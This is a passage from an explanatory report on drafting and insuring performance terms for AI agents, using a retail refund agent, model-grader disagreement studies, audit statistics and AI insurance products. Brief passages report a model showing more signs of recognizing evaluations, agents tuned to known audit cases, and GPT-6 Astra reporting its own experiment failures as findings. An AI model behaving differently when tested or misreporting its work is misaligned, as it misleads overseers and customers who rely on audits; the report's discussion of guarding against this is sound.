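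A larger experiment found that models' verdicts depended heavily on the wording of the question. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) put each of the 138 disputes that Waldon and colleagues had written to 15 models in nine ways. Some versions only reversed "yes or no" to "no or yes". Others asked whether the model disagreed that the policyholder was not covered. The model reached the same verdict all nine times in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute. GPT-4, the strongest model in the study, did so on five disputes, though it gave the same verdict at least eight times out of nine on 68.

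The double negatives would confuse many people too, so those figures come from a harsh test. But even without the four most troublesome versions, the models were consistent in only 33% of cases. A lawyer could therefore keep rephrasing the question until a model gave the answer the client wanted, which is a good reason to follow Newsom's advice and report every version.

GPT-4 matched the majority of human readers on 83% of the disputes after the researchers used the human answers to choose the most favorable cutoff. A program that answered "covered" every time would have matched on 61%, with a kappa of zero. If GPT-4 found coverage about as often as the people did, its kappa was about 0.64.

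One of GPT-4's mistakes concerned a sculptor who filled a bathtub with paint. The tub cracked and the paint damaged her walls. Her policy covered a sudden flow of *water* from an "internal source". GPT-4 strongly favored coverage, but only 17% of people thought she was covered. Part of the difference may be due to the question given to the models, which drew attention to the words "internal source". Those words plainly describe a bathtub, and the human readers didn't get that hint.

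These results are poor evidence about current models. Purushothama and colleagues deliberately chose models with little training beyond the basic stages, and GPT-4 dates from 2023. Today's models would probably do much better on the double negatives. Lawyers are still debating the practice. Sandgrund (2026) examines whether courts can use models this way in *The Plain and Ordinary Meaning of Insurance Contracts*, written for Colorado's lawyers, and calls Newsom's opinion "provocative".

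A better model could still hide disagreement among readers, which is what a drafter most needs to know about. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call it "ambiguity collapse" when a term has several legitimate readings and a model picks one. If half of all retailers think a complaint is resolved once the customer stops writing and half do not, a model that answers "yes" 100 times out of 100 is consistent but misleading, because repeating the question doesn't measure how divided people are. Waldon and colleagues found that the language model they tried could not reliably predict how divided human readers would be, although it improved after seeing examples of human answers.

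### The same measurement on AI behavior documents

AI researchers have run similar tests on the documents that developers publish about how their models should behave. The results matter to anyone who wants to write such a document into a contract, as in the earlier example of a vendor promising to follow OpenAI's Model Spec.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test, in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. For each pair, a model wrote a request that forced a choice between the two values. In one request, a user about to address a board of directors wanted a paragraph promising that a move to cloud computing would definitely cut costs by half, with no caveats. The models also wrote versions of each request in which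 the user clearly favored one of the values. This produced more than 410,000 requests.

Twelve models from four companies then answered the requests. For each request, Claude 4 Opus described a scale of possible answers, from 0 (strongly opposing a value) to 6 (strongly favoring it), and scored each model's answer on it. Zhang and colleagues measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the scores, a measure of how spread out they are. More than 70,000 requests produced substantial disagreement.

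They next examined five OpenAI models that were all supposed to follow the Model Spec. Three other models, Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, graded each answer against the document, and the majority decided. The graders rejected all five answers in 0.7% of cases where the five models had answered similarly, and in 9.7% of cases where they had differed most. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign of faults in the document, since five varied answers ought to include an acceptable one if the rules allow any. The evidence is reasonable but not conclusive, because OpenAI trained all five models and they may share a weakness.

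The graders also disagreed with each other. Across 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet objected to 48.1%, o3 to 35.5% and Gemini to 36.5%.

| Graders | Raw agreement | Approximate Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet and o3 | 67.5% | 0.34 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% | 0.44 |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 0.50 |

The kappas in the table are calculated from the agreement rates and how often each grader objected. Zhang and colleagues report a single Fleiss' kappa of 0.42 for all three graders. Fleiss' kappa applies the same correction for chance to more than two readers.

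The researchers read the disputed cases and found that most came from different interpretations, not carelessness. In one, a parent wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and a model supplied it. The o3 grader accepted the answer because nothing in it was false. Claude 4 Sonnet rejected it because leaving out well-established science made it inaccurate. The document required accuracy but did not specify whether an omission could breach that requirement. An adjuster could face the same difficulty if the refund agent truthfully told a customer about a store credit but left out the right to a cash refund.

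These rates would overstate disagreement in everyday use, because the researchers designed the requests to be difficult. They are a better guide to litigation, since companies rarely go to court over easy cases.

Two methods made models' judgments more consistent in the study by He and colleagues, and both follow legal practice. In the first, a program repeatedly rewrote a rule to reduce disagreement among a panel of models, much as a government agency issues detailed regulations under a vague statute. The second gave the models instructions for interpreting rules, similar to the conventions that judges use for reading statutes.

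He and his colleagues measured disagreement as entropy, which is zero when every reader gives the same answer and highest when readers are evenly divided. For ten readers answering a yes-or-no question, the entropy is 1 bit if they split five to five and about 0.47 bits if they split nine to one. In the refund contract, a rewrite might define "resolved", and an interpretive instruction might tell readers to prefer the meaning that serves the retailer's stated purpose.

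### Readers who agree and are wrong

Readers can easily agree on what a bad term requires. If the contract defined a complaint as resolved "when its status in the ticketing system is 'closed'", any two adjusters would agree on nearly every claim, with a kappa close to 1, but the retailer would still have lost $300,000.

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models against behavior documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. GPT-4.1 wrote test requests for each of 118 rules, and the researchers kept 20 per rule, or 2,360 in all. Models then graded the answers. Under one of OpenAI's rules, models were to help prevent imminent harm, but to offer only a disclaimer and generic advice. Several models responded to an emergency by explaining how to perform CPR, and the graders marked them all as breaking the rule. That reading is defensible from the rule's wording but perverse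 given its aim of preventing imminent harm, and the low scores made the models look indifferent to whether somebody died.

Graders can also share a bias. Ahmed and colleagues had each company's model grade that company's own answers, then compared the scores with the average from three companies' graders. The scores were similar, which is some evidence that the graders weren't simply favoring their own makers. But the comparison can't reveal a bias that all three share. Gur-Arieh and colleagues warn that different models may interpret unclear terms in the same way, so asking five models may add little to asking one.

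Readers from the same trade may agree on an interpretation that people outside it would reject. If every reader in a test sells complaint software, they may all say that a closed ticket is resolved, even though a group of retail managers could all say it isn't.

Graders can also agree on the same mark for responses that differ greatly in quality. Zhang and colleagues describe a request for instructions on building weapons for self-defense. All the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a gun, but only some suggested safer ways for the user to protect themselves. The graders passed all of them. If a contract term requires only that the refund agent stay within its rules, an agent that helps customers would likewise get the same mark as one that turns most of them away.

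### A test to run before signing

For the refund contract, the vendor and the retailer could test "resolves customer complaints" on cases like these, which could plausibly be argued either way.

| What the agent does | Why it might count as resolved | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds $80 for a parcel that tracking shows as delivered, without asking any questions | The customer is satisfied and may be telling the truth | The agent checked nothing |
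| Pays a baseless $30 complaint that staff would have paid as goodwill | It did what the retailer's own staff do | The retailer owed nothing |
| Gives a refund to a customer who asked for a replacement | The customer got full value | The customer still has no product |
| Correctly rejects a baseless complaint, and the customer complains again the next day | The decision was right | The complaint is open again |
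| Pays $200 to a customer who is owed $230, and closes the ticket | It paid all it was allowed to pay | It should have passed the case to a person |
| Passes a complaint to staff, who settle it correctly nine days later | The customer got the right result | The agent did not settle it |

A language model can help write more cases. The method of Zhang and colleagues is easy to adapt. One picks two things the retailer wants, such as speed and accuracy, and asks the model for complaints in which the agent can't achieve both. Several models can then judge the cases, and the ones they disagree on are good candidates for the human readers. The human readers still need to see a sample of the cases the models agree on, because the models may share a bias.

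The test itself could go like this:

1. Before anyone else sees the cases, the vendor and the retailer each write down the result they want in every case. If they disagree, they have found a problem in the deal as well as in the wording.
2. They recruit about 30 readers who had no part in the negotiations, in equal numbers from retail complaints departments, software companies and claims adjusting. Ben-Shahar, Strahilevitz and colleagues, in *Interpreting a Contract*, similarly recommend surveying people like those whom the contract binds.
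3. Each reader works alone on perhaps 16 cases, including a few that seem clear in each direction to catch people who aren't paying attention.
4. Half of the readers learn that the insurer pays if the agent failed, and half learn that it pays only if the agent did not. If the two halves answer differently, the readers are responding to the money.
5. Readers answer "resolved", "not resolved" or "can't decide", give a reason in one sentence, and estimate how many of the others will agree.
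6. The companies calculate raw agreement and Fleiss' kappa for the whole set and for each trade separately, and then look at the split on each case.

If each reader needs half an hour, the exercise takes 15 hours in total. The split on each case is more useful than the overall kappa because it shows what to fix. The readers' reasons help show whether they chose different meanings of "resolved" or set different thresholds for the same meaning.

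Thirty readers are enough to find serious disagreement but not to measure it precisely. If 21 of them say the $80 refund did not resolve the complaint, the best estimate is that 70% of similar readers would agree, but the true figure could plausibly be from about 51% to 85%.

Ben-Shahar and colleagues would adopt a reading that a clear majority supports, and treat the term as ambiguous if there is no such majority. An American insurer should want more than a clear majority, because courts read ambiguous terms against the drafter. If nine readers gave sensible explanations for the minority reading, that would be some evidence that it is reasonable. An English insurer has less reason to worry about a 70–30 split, because the test for ambiguity in the Reilly case is stricter.

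After rewriting the term, the companies should test it on new readers and new cases. A drafter can always reword the term to settle the six disputes in the table, but the next dispute will probably be one that isn't there. The companies should also compare the majority's answers with the results they wrote down at the start. If readers now agree that a closed ticket is a resolved complaint, but the retailer wanted the opposite, the new wording is worse even though it is clearer.

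A party that runs the test alone takes a risk. If an insurer learns that half of readers misunderstand an exclusion and sells the policy unchanged, a policyholder who obtains the results can argue that the insurer knew about the other reading. Solan and colleagues point to an American contract rule that favors the party who didn't know about a difference in understanding over the one who did. If both companies run the test together, they avoid this risk and get a set of decided cases to attach to the contract as examples.

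## Write a performance term that can be checked

Readers can agree on which complaints the refund agent resolved and still disagree about whether it resolved enough of them, because "resolves customer complaints" contains no number. Read literally, the phrase requires the agent to get every complaint right, so one mistake would put the vendor in breach, while a loose reading requires very little. A term is checkable if an outsider could apply it to the records and get an answer the drafters would recognize.

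### The parts of the term

| Part | For the refund agent | Likely dispute if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Task and its limits | Settle complaints about online orders, and refund only customers who are owed money, up to $200 | Whether complaints about store purchases count |
| Metric | The share of complaints the agent decides correctly | The vendor counts closed tickets |
| Case sample | 400 complaints drawn at random from all those the agent received | The vendor picks easy ones |
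| Grading rule | Two reviewers apply the retailer's refund policy, and a third settles splits | Each company marks its own way |
| Threshold | 95% promised, with a breach at 372 or fewer correct out of 400 | Whether one unlucky sample is a breach |
| Time window | One quarter | A terrible week disappears into a good year |
| Model version | The version named in a schedule | Which model the promise describes |
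| Permitted changes | Security fixes at once, other changes after a retest | Each company blames the other's change |
| What follows a breach | The vendor repays wrongful refunds, up to a cap | The retailer proves a breach but can't prove its loss |

Drafters are probably most likely to forget the model version, because product names leave it out. *Fable 5.2 vs Fable 5.1* (Sobel, 2026) reports how two releases of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did on 26 coding tasks in a test by the data company Snorkel AI. The pass rate rose from 53% for version 5.1 to 71% for version 5.2. The exact gap is uncertain with only 26 tasks, but a warranty that named only "Claude Fable 5" would cover both versions. The next release could also be worse at the one task the retailer cares about.

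### How many errors prove a breach

Suppose the vendor warrants that the agent decides 95% of complaints correctly, and an auditor checks 400 complaints chosen at random. An agent that is right exactly 95% of the time should get about 380 of them right, but luck will move the count up or down. If the agent decides each complaint correctly with probability p, the chance of exactly k correct decisions out of n is

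P(k) = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways of choosing k complaints from n. Adding up P(k) for every count that triggers payment gives the chance that the warranty pays.

If a payment is due whenever the observed rate is below 95%, meaning 379 or fewer correct, an agent whose true rate is exactly the promised 95% fails the audit 44% of the time. Lowering the trigger to 372 or fewer cuts this to about 5%, and the audit still catches most agents whose true rate has slipped to 92%.

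| Audit and trigger | Pays when the true rate is exactly 95% | Pays when the true rate is 92% |
|---|---|---|
| 400 cases, 379 or fewer correct | 44.1% | 98.7% |
| 400 cases, 372 or fewer correct | 4.8% | 79.4% |
| 100 cases, 94 or fewer correct | 38.4% | 82.0% |
| 100 cases, 90 or fewer correct | 2.8% | 27.8% |

With 100 cases, no payment trigger works well. Paying at 90 or fewer correct protects the vendor but misses nearly three-quarters of agents whose true accuracy is 92%. Raising the trigger to 91 catches 41% of them, but an agent whose true accuracy is exactly 95% then fails 6.3% of the time.

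Even 400 cases can't reliably detect a small shortfall. An agent that is right 94% of the time fails the 372 test in only 23% of audits, and failing becomes as likely as passing only when the true rate drops to about 93%. A retailer that signs this term should understand that it will often have no remedy when an agent falls slightly short of the promised 95%.

The retailer could ask for the opposite rule, under which the vendor pays unless the sample rules out a rate of 95% or less. The vendor would then need at least 388 correct decisions. An agent at exactly 95% would reach 388 only 3.6% of the time, but even an agent at 98% would fall short in about 6% of audits. A result between 373 and 387 doesn't establish whether the vendor kept its promise, so the contract has to specify who bears the uncertainty. Under the 372 rule, the retailer bears it, which matches the usual burden of proof in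 a claim for breach. A retailer with enough bargaining power might split the range, for instance by negotiating a free retest for any result below 380.

Frequent audits weaken the vendor's protection. If an agent that performs at exactly 95% has a 4.8% chance of failing each audit, its chance of failing at least one in a year is 18% with quarterly audits and 45% with monthly ones. An honest vendor is therefore about as likely to fail at least one monthly audit in a year under the careful trigger as to fail a single audit under the careless one.

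The graders' error rate also has to be smaller than the shortfall they are looking for. If they mark 2% of the agent's correct decisions as errors and never make the opposite mistake, an agent that is right 95% of the time will appear to be right about 93% of the time and will fail the 372 test in roughly half of audits. If readers disagree on 5% of cases in a trial of the wording, an audit against a 99% warranty would mostly measure disagreement between graders.

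### Basis risk

An audit can measure accuracy perfectly and still lead to the wrong payment. Suppose two AI agents each handle 10,000 complaints a month for different retailers. One gets 8% of them wrong and overpays by $10 each time, which costs its retailer $8,000. The other gets 3% wrong and overpays by $180 each time, which costs its retailer $54,000. A warranty of 95% accuracy would pay only the first retailer, even though the second lost more.

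Parametric insurance pays a preset amount when a measurement crosses a threshold. It is attractive because nobody has to investigate the loss. Its main drawback is what insurers call basis risk, the chance that the policy pays when there was no loss or does not pay when there was one. The Geneva Association, an insurance research body, reports that some insurers are trying parametric triggers for specific AI failures, to simplify claims while so much about the risk is uncertain.

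Measuring the loss itself removes most of the problem. Barker, a company whose AI values luxury assets that borrowers use as collateral, pays the difference if its valuations are wrong, and the reinsurer Munich Re covers those payments. That difference both triggers the payment and determines its amount. However, somebody has to establish what the asset was actually worth.

The refund audit can also estimate a total from a sample. If reviewers find 40 wrongful refunds averaging $60 among 400 complaints, the agent wrongly refunded about $6 per complaint, or about $360,000 in a quarter with 60,000 complaints. The estimate has a margin of error, but the $200 limit keeps a few huge payments from distorting it.

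A second mismatch can arise between the vendor's sales contract and its insurance policy. If the vendor owes the retailer money at 372 or fewer correct decisions, but its insurer pays only at 360 or fewer, the vendor has no cover from 361 to 372. The simplest fix is for the policy to adopt the sales contract's definitions and threshold by reference.

### What insurers sell

Munich Re has insured AI performance since 2018 under the name aiSure. One version, offered with the Bermuda-based insurer Mosaic, provides up to €15 million of cover. In The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads*, Mosaic's head of AI underwriting, Dennis Bertram, said the threshold comes from what the AI vendor guaranteed to its customer. The insurer writes it into the policy and checks it against existing data on actual outcomes. His examples were a property valuation within 10% of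 the final sale price, a quality-control system that finds 95% of defects, and a fraud detector that catches 98% of fraudulent transactions.

Valuations and fraud detection suit a numeric trigger because a sale or a confirmed fraud eventually shows whether the system was right. No later event shows that a refund was undeserved, so the refund agent needs human graders. Before anyone signed these examples, the fraud guarantee would need a limit on false alarms, and the valuation promise would need to state how many valuations have to fall within 10%.

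Munich Re describes the Mosaic product as having a "parametric-like structure", whereas Bertram told The Royal Gazette that the product ultimately reimburses payments the vendor owes under its contract. Both descriptions can be right if the threshold determines whether the insurer pays and the vendor's guarantee determines how much. The vendor would then face little basis risk, but its customer could face a lot, depending on how well the guarantee matches the customer's losses.

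aiSure defines failure differently from one version to the next. In Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the contractual liability version lets a vendor guarantee that its model will catch *all* fraud, with a payout for the loss from each fraud it misses. If a detector missed 15 frauds out of 1,000, that guarantee would pay 15 times, while Bertram's 98% guarantee would pay nothing. The version for a company's own losses has the example of a carmaker whose quality-control AI drifts past an agreed error rate. The general liability version responds to lawsuits, such as claims of discrimination, and seems to have no performance number at all.

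Munich Re's *Insure the performance of your Artificial Intelligence solutions* gives another standard. In its example, a bank replaces its property valuers with AI, and Munich Re pays for the bank's loss if the AI makes a mistake "that a human valuer would not have made". This standard makes sense because it compares the AI with the valuers it replaced, but valuers disagree with each other. Settling a claim would require something like a panel of valuers working from the same information, and a rule for what happens if two out of five would have made the AI's mistake.

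Armilla, an insurance company specializing in AI, sells two products with very different triggers. Its warranty pays if the AI "misses a contractually defined threshold", according to *Protecting AI Solution Developers with Guaranteed Performance*. The customer examples on the same page are vaguer. One vendor used the warranty to guarantee "accurate outputs and minimal hallucinations", which isn't a threshold. A broker quoted in Weldon's *Chatbots Can Go Awry. Is There an Insurance Hedge for That?* (2025) says the warranty pays if a chatbot operates outside its defined parameters *and* causes financial loss. Under ordinary errors and omissions cover, he says, the customer would have to sue the technology company first. A retailer should check whether it has to prove a loss as well as a missed target.

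Armilla's other product is a liability policy developed with the insurer Chaucer. The companies' 2025 announcement in Insurance Journal lists hallucinations, drift and other "deviations from expected AI behaviour". It doesn't specify whose expectations count, the same gap as in the Philadelphia form, so the vendor's insurer could again argue that the agent worked.

These are all sellers' descriptions, and a court would apply the policy itself. Some exclusion wording is public, including the definition of generative AI in the Insurance Services Office's optional exclusion. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, reprint the definition and object that it includes both programs that only produce content and agents that take actions, although the risks are quite different. They also recommend that insurers exclude losses caused by failures of the underlying model,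 including hallucinations, because one faulty model could produce claims from thousands of businesses at once. That would protect insurers, but the model is involved in almost every wrong refund. They concede that without proper logs it is often impossible to tell the model's error from a mistake in how the vendor set it up.

| Product | What counts as failure, as the seller describes it | What the buyer still needs to see |
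|---|---|---|
| aiSure with Mosaic | Missing the accuracy the vendor guaranteed | The sample, and how the guarantee sets the payment |
| aiSure for a bank's own AI | A mistake a human valuer would not have made | Who the human is, and how to settle disagreement |
| Armilla's warranty | Missing a threshold in the contract | The threshold, and whether the customer must prove a loss |
| Armilla and Chaucer's liability policy | Hallucination, drift or unexpected behavior | Whose expectations count |

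### A certificate in place of a threshold

AIUC-1 is a certification for AI agents, launched in 2025 by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). Trout and colleagues compared it with three other frameworks and found that only AIUC-1 requires agents to reach set scores on standardized tests, which are repeated every quarter. ISO 42001, a better-known international standard, requires reliability testing but sets no benchmark, so a vendor that promises ISO 42001 certification hasn't promised any particular accuracy. Trout and two coauthors work for AIUC, as they disclose in the paper.

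The first policy tied to the certificate covers ElevenLabs voice agents, which went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. That averages 417 tests per category, about the size of the refund audit. But ElevenLabs's announcement includes neither the policy's wording nor the number of failed tests, which is needed to calculate an error rate. The tests are also adversarial simulations, designed to provoke failures, so they would be a poor guide to how often an agent mishandles an ordinary complaint about a late parcel.

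AIUC accredits the auditors itself. Schellman (2026) was the first it accredited, and BSI now also audits vendors' operational controls. The auditors collect evidence and write reports, while AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, AIUC's staff also help a vendor fix its gaps before testing it.

The security executive Lenny Zeltser points out that AIUC also wrote the standard and sells the insurance. His article *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* compares this to companies paying the agencies that rated their debt, an arrangement that contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders answer that losses on certified agents would hurt their own insurance business. The strength of that answer depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears itself rather than passing to other insurers.

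A retailer's more immediate problem is the certificate's scope. AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", and the vendor chooses which agent, tools and data to include. Zeltser advises buyers to ask exactly which model versions the audit covered and to request the latest quarterly results. A vendor whose insurance is tied to the certificate also has to check how a lapse in compliance would affect its cover. Trout and colleagues think a lapse could give an insurer grounds to refuse a claim, as already happens with security certificates in cyber insurance.

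### What a test score misses

Writing a benchmark score into a contract is risky, although vendors often quote these scores and someone else has already done the measuring. Benchmarks are standard sets of test tasks, and two models with similar scores can differ in how well they do real work. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) graded both by hand on tasks from Epoch's own work. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, and none of the six models tested met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. If a contract required only a certain index score, the vendor could replace Fable 5.2 with GPT-6.2 Astra and remain in compliance while the customer got noticeably worse work.

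What the 65% measures also matters. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the first round of the test, in which the two leading models also averaged 65%. That was the share of items on a grading checklist that the models satisfied, and Epoch would still have rejected or revised their work on every task. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying so little room to answer that 22% of the runs returned nothing, and then reported those failures as a finding about the models. A refund agent could similarly identify the customer, find the order and write a polite reply, but pay money that wasn't owed. It would score 75% on a four-item checklist despite making the wrong decision, so the metric should count whole decisions instead of checklist items.

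Hong and her colleagues give three reasons why models do better on benchmarks than on real work. Designers often calibrate benchmarks against earlier AI systems instead of people, they choose tasks that are easy to grade, and developers train models to do well on them. The Epoch test is also limited, because its first round had only 11 tasks, all from one employer, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Models also did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones. Deciding refunds under a written policy is fairly well defined, so the gap between benchmark results and real work may be smaller for a refund agent.

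Which of two models ranks higher can also depend on the test. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that GPT-6 Astra beat Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on Epoch's index but lost by 164 to 167 on the software engineering part. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, found that GPT-6.2 Astra came first on their 206-task benchmark, built around the fields where they expect AI to matter most, yet they call the model bad at software engineering. According to Mantell and Stewart, Epoch reviewed eight benchmarks in October, verified one, found three flawed, and had too little information to judge the rest. If a contract relies on a public benchmark, it should specify the version of the answer key, since Anthropic's corrections to the airline test changed one model's score by almost 18 points.

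A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), reports that the model showed more signs of recognizing evaluations. That doesn't prove it would treat a test complaint more carefully than a real one, but a contract can avoid the question by requiring an audit of complaints the agent has already handled. The auditor picks them after the quarter ends, so neither the agent nor the vendor can single them out in advance.

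The same timing makes it harder to tune the agent to the test. A vendor that sees the audit cases in advance can adjust its prompts until the agent gets those cases right, without improving on anything else. The worked examples in the contract should therefore guide the graders but not be used as audit cases, and the auditor should use new complaints each quarter.

### When the agent stays the same and the score falls

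An agent that passed its first audit can fail its fourth even if nobody has changed it. Slides from the Casualty Actuarial Society (2023) distinguish two causes: covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes, and concept drift, in which the correct answer for a given input changes.

Suppose the agent decides 98% of complaints about delivery correctly but only 85% of complaints about damaged goods. If 80% of complaints concern delivery and the rest concern damaged goods, its overall accuracy is 95.4%. If the retailer starts selling glassware and the two kinds of complaint become equally common, accuracy drops to 91.5% and the vendor will probably fail the audit. Concept drift would occur if the retailer shortened its refund period from 30 days to 14, because the right answer to a complaint made on day 20 would change.

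It seems fair for the vendor to bear the risk of ordinary changes in the mix, such as the rush after Christmas, because it can foresee them and include them in its price. The retailer should bear the risk of changes it makes itself, at least until the vendor has had time to adapt. For larger shifts, the auditor can grade each type of complaint separately and combine the results using the mix that the companies expected when they signed. In the glassware example, that would bring the score back to 95.4%.

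Insurers face the same problem when they set a price. Munich Re looks for risks such as data drift and estimates the chance of future underperformance from a model's record. This assumes that the future will resemble the record. Trout and colleagues doubt that this will work for agents, because the length of the tasks agents can complete alone is doubling about every four months. They propose that insurers rely more on fresh tests. For a vendor, that probably means shorter policies and a retest whenever the model changes.

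### Numbers and reasonable care

The contract could require the vendor to use "reasonable care" instead of setting a number, leaving a court to decide afterward what that meant. American courts often judge carelessness by comparing a precaution's cost with the harm it could be expected to prevent. Suppose an automatic check of the customer's order would have cost $8,000 a year, and without it there was a 10% chance each year of losing $300,000. The check would have prevented an expected loss of $30,000 a year, so leaving it out was careless.

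An open standard such as "reasonable care" can cover failures nobody listed, and an agent can't satisfy it just by hitting a numerical target. Even if the refund agent had met a target for closing complaints, a judge could still ask why nobody checked the orders. What counts as reasonable also changes with the technology. A safeguard that was unusual in 2025 may be ordinary by 2027, and the vendor would then be expected to provide it.

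But reasonable care concerns what the vendor did, and a careful vendor can sell an agent that performs badly. The wind farm contractor was not negligent, and E.ON recovered its money only because the contract also promised a result. Open-ended standards like reasonable care are also slow and expensive to enforce, because both companies will need experts. Trout and colleagues expect that a certificate will almost never decide a negligence case by itself, though the records behind it may help the vendor's defense.

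A contract can grade each case by an open-ended standard and judge overall performance by a number. The Remote Labor Index, which measures AI on real freelance projects, works this way. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with a paid professional's and decide whether a client would accept it, and the index reports the share of projects that pass. Fable 5 reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. A contract could use such a percentage without anyone having to define good architecture or good animation in advance.

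The number should be a minimum, and reaching it should not excuse the vendor from everything else. If 95% were enough, the vendor would have no reason under the contract to prevent a rare, expensive failure among the remaining 5%. With both terms, the retailer gets a quick payment when the system fails the audit and can still sue over carelessness when the audit misses something. The vendor takes on more risk and will presumably charge for it.

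### The refund clause, redrafted

The following would replace "resolves customer complaints" in the sales contract:

1. The agent will settle complaints about online orders on their merits and refund only customers who are owed money. It will pass any claim above $200 to the retailer's staff.
2. A decision is correct if a competent complaints manager, applying the refund policy in Schedule 1, would accept it. Refunds within that policy's goodwill allowance are correct.
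3. After each quarter ends, an auditor chosen by both companies will draw 400 complaints at random from those the agent received. The auditor will leave out complaints that a rule required the agent to pass to staff, up to 5% of the total. Any other complaint the agent did not decide counts as wrong.
4. Two reviewers will grade each decision separately, and a third will settle any difference.
5. The vendor promises that 95% of decisions will be correct. It breaches this promise if 372 or fewer of the 400 are correct.
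6. The agent will use the model version named in Schedule 2. The vendor may fix security faults at once. Before any other change, it will run the new version on 400 past complaints, have them graded under clause 4, and make the change only if more than 372 are correct.
7. The retailer will give 14 days' notice before changing its refund policy or its instructions to the agent. Until then, reviewers will apply the old ones.
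8. The agent will stop paying refunds once a day's total reaches twice the previous quarter's daily average, and will resume only when a named manager at the retailer approves.
9. If the vendor breaches clause 5, it will repay the quarter's wrongful refunds, as estimated from the sample. If it breaches clause 8, it will repay every wrongful refund made after the agent should have stopped. Its total liability under this clause is $500,000 a year.
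10. Meeting clauses 5 and 8 does not excuse the vendor from using reasonable care in building and monitoring the agent.
11. Wrongful refunds with the same cause are a single loss.

If each reviewer needs six minutes per complaint, the grading takes about 80 hours a quarter, plus time for the complaints on which reviewers disagree. That is reasonable for an agent that can lose $300,000 in a week, but a small shop would need a cheaper arrangement, probably one based on clause 8 alone.

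Clause 8 is there because the audit could easily miss the original loss. Suppose the agent handled 60,000 complaints that quarter and got everything right except the 3,000 baseless refunds. Its accuracy would be exactly 95%, and it would have a 95% chance of passing the audit. Auditing 400 complaints every week would catch the bad week, but an agent at exactly 95% accuracy would then have a 92% chance of failing at least one audit a year.

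A daily limit needs no sampling because the payment records already contain the total. If proper refunds usually come to $30,000 a day, the baseless ones would have added $60,000 on the Monday. The agent would have had to stop once the day's refunds reached $60,000, about $40,000 of which would have been baseless. If it carried on for the rest of the week, the vendor would owe the retailer the other $260,000 under clause 9. Whether the vendor also owed the first $40,000 would depend on clause 10, and on whether a careful vendor would have made the agent look up the order before it paid.

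## Choose who decides and by what procedure

The redrafted refund clause leaves open some questions that no audit can answer, such as whether a careful vendor would have made the agent look up each order before paying. Unless the contract and the insurance policies name somebody to answer them, the insurer's adjuster answers them first. A court answers them only if somebody is willing to pay for a lawsuit.

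### How an insurer decides a claim

Suppose the retailer demands $300,000 from the vendor. The vendor has to notify its insurer promptly, because technology errors and omissions policies usually cover only claims made and reported during the policy period or shortly afterward. If the vendor spends four months trying to settle without telling the insurer, it can lose its coverage before anyone has considered what the agent was intended to do. It can also lose coverage by admitting fault or paying the retailer without the insurer's consent.

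The insurer gives the claim to an adjuster, who may be an employee or a contractor, and usually sends a reservation of rights early. An insurer that takes over the defense without sending one may have to pay anyway, as Aetna did for the first four floods in Carter Lake. The adjuster collects records and interviews people, and the vendor has a duty to cooperate. The adjuster may hire an engineer to examine the agent and an accountant to calculate the loss, and the vendor can hire its own experts. The insurer then decides, often on a lawyer's advice, whether to pay the claim, offer part of it, or refuse and cite the terms it relies on. The vendor can reply with more evidence, complain to a regulator, or sue.

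An American insurer owes its policyholder a duty of good faith throughout. It has to investigate properly and seriously consider reasonable offers to settle within the policy limit. In many states, an insurer that refuses a claim without a reasonable basis can owe damages beyond the policy limit, but courts generally don't find bad faith if the claim was fairly debatable. Since 2017, insurance contracts under English law have included an implied promise to pay within a reasonable time. Here too, an insurer doesn't break the promise merely by disputing a claim on reasonable grounds.

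Evidence that readers disagree about what "intended" means helps an American vendor win its insurance claim, because courts read ambiguous terms against the insurer. But the same evidence helps the insurer show that its refusal to pay was reasonable, so the vendor is less likely to collect anything extra for the delay.

### Readings that never reach a court

An adjuster can settle what "intended" means by how they word the question for the expert, without discussing the term itself. An engineer asked whether the agent exceeded its authorization will check the $200 limit and say no, but the same engineer will say "none" if asked how many of the customers were owed money. Both answers are correct, and either could go into the file as the finding on whether the agent worked. An adjuster who picks the narrower question, about authorization, may sincerely think it is the natural one.

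Many policyholders can't afford to challenge the result. Suppose the agent paid only 300 baseless refunds, so the vendor owes the retailer $30,000, and the insurer refuses to cover it because the agent "performed as instructed". The vendor thinks it has a 70% chance of winning in court, which makes the claim worth $21,000, but a lawsuit would cost $50,000. Even where a successful policyholder can recover its legal costs, the vendor might lose and have to pay them itself. It will probably accept a $10,000 settlement or give up, and the adjuster's reading will stand.

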